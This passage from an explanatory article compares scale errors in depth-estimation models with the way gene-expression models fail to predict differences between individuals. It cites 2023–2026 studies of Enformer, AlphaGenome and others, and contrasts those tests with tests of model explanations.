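Many current models predict only relative depth, which leaves the scale unknown. Recent work measures how much supplying the scale reduces their error. In *UniMetric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that reconstruct scenes from sequences of images rather than a single photograph. They used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to estimate plausible heights for familiar objects such as cars and doors. For each sequence, they then chose the single scale that best matched the reconstructed heights to these estimates.

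The error is the average gap between predicted and true depth, as a fraction of true depth. Across the nine models, supplying the scale reduced it from 0.892 to 0.338 on driving and roadside scenes, and from 0.671 to 0.379 on scenes recorded by robots or handheld devices. Predicting zero depth everywhere would score 1, so most of the unscaled models did little better than that on driving scenes. One model, π³, already had roughly the right scale, and its error fell only from 0.330 to 0.190.

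The correction multiplies every depth in a sequence by the same number, so it doesn't change Eigen and colleagues' scale-invariant error, although it reduces the error on depths by more than half.

The remaining error could come from a poor estimate of the scale or from mistakes in the reconstructed shapes. In a controlled test with exact relative heights and up to 50 observations per sequence, Yang and colleagues' method estimated the scale with an average error of 1.1% to 2.2%. The larger errors on real reconstructions therefore probably come mostly from the reconstructions themselves, including mistakes in the heights the method measures on them.

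A single scale is often not enough, even when researchers fit it to the true depths. *Any to Full* (2026) finds that relative-depth models use different scales in different parts of one image. Such an error cancels between two points in the same region but not between points in different regions. In the three settings that *Learning Image-Adaptive Scale Fields for Metric Depth Recovery* (2026) compares, the relative error of the model Depth Anything 3 was between 0.18 and 0.21 with one scale for the whole image, and 0.07 or 0.08 with a scale that varied across the image.

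*The Midas Touch for Metric Depth* (2026) reports similar results for Depth Anything V2. One overall fit to the true depths left errors between 0.043 and 0.260 in five tests, and local corrections reduced them to between 0.009 and 0.086. But the local corrections used scattered measurements of true depth, so the lower errors reflect that extra information as well as the model's predictions.

By default, *SpatialBench* (2026) multiplies each predicted depth map by the median ratio of true to predicted depth before it computes any depth score. Its scores therefore do not penalise a wrong overall scale, even though they have the same names as ordinary depth errors. Readers of depth benchmarks need to check whether the testers corrected the scale before scoring.

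### Gene expression from DNA

Depth models often predict relations well and levels badly. Models that predict gene expression (how much RNA a cell makes from a gene) have had the opposite problem. They predict which genes are more active than others, but often fail to predict which of two people expresses a given gene more.

These models take as input the DNA around the start of a gene. Developers train them on a reference genome, a standard human sequence, so each gene appears in only one version. To test the models on real people, researchers insert a person's genetic variants into the reference sequence, run the model, and compare its prediction with the gene's expression in that person's cells.

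Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, calculated two rank correlations between predicted and measured expression for 421 people and 3,259 genes. Each gene had at least one nearby variant with a statistically significant link to expression. One correlation compared different genes within a person, and the other compared different people at the same gene.

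| Model | Average correlation across genes |
|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.55 |
| ExPecto | 0.52 |
| Basenji2 | 0.51 |
| Xpresso | 0.32 |

Across people, the correlations were centred close to zero for all four models. Simple linear models, fitted separately to each gene's nearby variants, did much better, so the DNA contained usable information about the differences.

Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, found the same pattern in brain tissue from 839 people. Enformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with average expression across 13,397 genes. The correlation across people, calculated separately for each of 6,825 genes, averaged 0.01 and ranged from −0.76 to 0.84.

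#### Effects with the wrong sign

Enformer's predictions were significantly correlated with expression across people for 598 genes, but the correlation was negative for 195 of them, about a third. For *DDX11*, the correlation was 0.85, and Enformer relied on the same variant that a separate statistical analysis had identified as the cause. For *GSTM3*, the correlation was −0.49, so people with higher predicted expression tended to have lower actual expression.

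Over random pairs of people, a gene's expression changes by zero on average, so the best change skill that rescaling can achieve is again the squared correlation, about 0.72 for *DDX11*. If the correlation is negative, shrinking the predicted differences reduces the error, but it stays above the no-change baseline's error until every predicted difference is zero.

Sasse and colleagues traced the wrong signs to a few variants per gene. For 85% of the 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants dominated the differences that Enformer predicted between people. Where the predictions were in the wrong direction, these variants almost always had predicted effects opposite to their observed associations with expression. A mistake about one influential variant can therefore reverse the predictions for a gene.

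Huang and colleagues found that the four models' correlations agreed more in strength than in direction. The models seem to detect that a variant matters without reliably predicting whether it raises or lowers expression. A score that ignores direction, such as the norm difference used for restaurant reviews, would not show this failure.

The high correlations across genes may also come partly from the easy task of telling active genes from inactive ones. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, attribute the correlations largely to this distinction. The scores were higher where expression split more clearly into two groups. An easy distinction can also raise R² on reviews.

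#### Later models

Newer models have improved, but the gap remains. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* describes a model, AlphaGenome, that also predicts expression from DNA and correctly predicts that one variant lowers expression of the gene *APOL4*. In September 2025, *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* reported a test in which the model was significantly better than its predecessor at predicting differences between people but still had key limitations. The test used correlation because the predicted and measured values were on different scales, so it could not show whether the predicted differences were the right size.

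Another approach is to train models on many people's genomes, so that the training data includes different versions of the same gene. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025) report in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction* that this helps models predict the effects of variants. In January 2026, *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* described a version of Enformer trained further on DNA and blood samples from 670 people. The further training improved its predictions of differences between people outside the training data, but only for genes in the training data. The model had apparently learned the effects of particular variants rather than rules that apply throughout the genome.

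In June 2026, *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* still described models trained on a single reference genome as struggling with differences between people. Zhang and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that personal prediction was far from solved in the context of disease.

### How these tests differ from tests of an explanation

These predictors describe patients, scenes and cells, whereas an explanation describes a model, which a tester can run on any input. In treatment-effect data, one outcome in every pair is missing, but a tester of explanations can obtain both outputs, so the rarity of one condition can't hide an error like predictor A's. The 10% penalty for choosing predictors by observed outcomes comes partly from missing data, so it doesn't carry over to explanations.

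Running the model also determines the level. Yang and colleagues had to infer a scene's scale from the likely heights of cars and doors, whereas a tester can run the model on one input in each group and correct the shared error with an anchored prediction.

The pairs in the gene studies are also harder to interpret than edited reviews. Two people differ at many places in their DNA, and their gene expression depends on things like age and health too, so even a perfect model of DNA would not predict it exactly. With a review, a tester can change one phrase and leave the rest alone, so any change in output must come from the edit or from randomness in the model.
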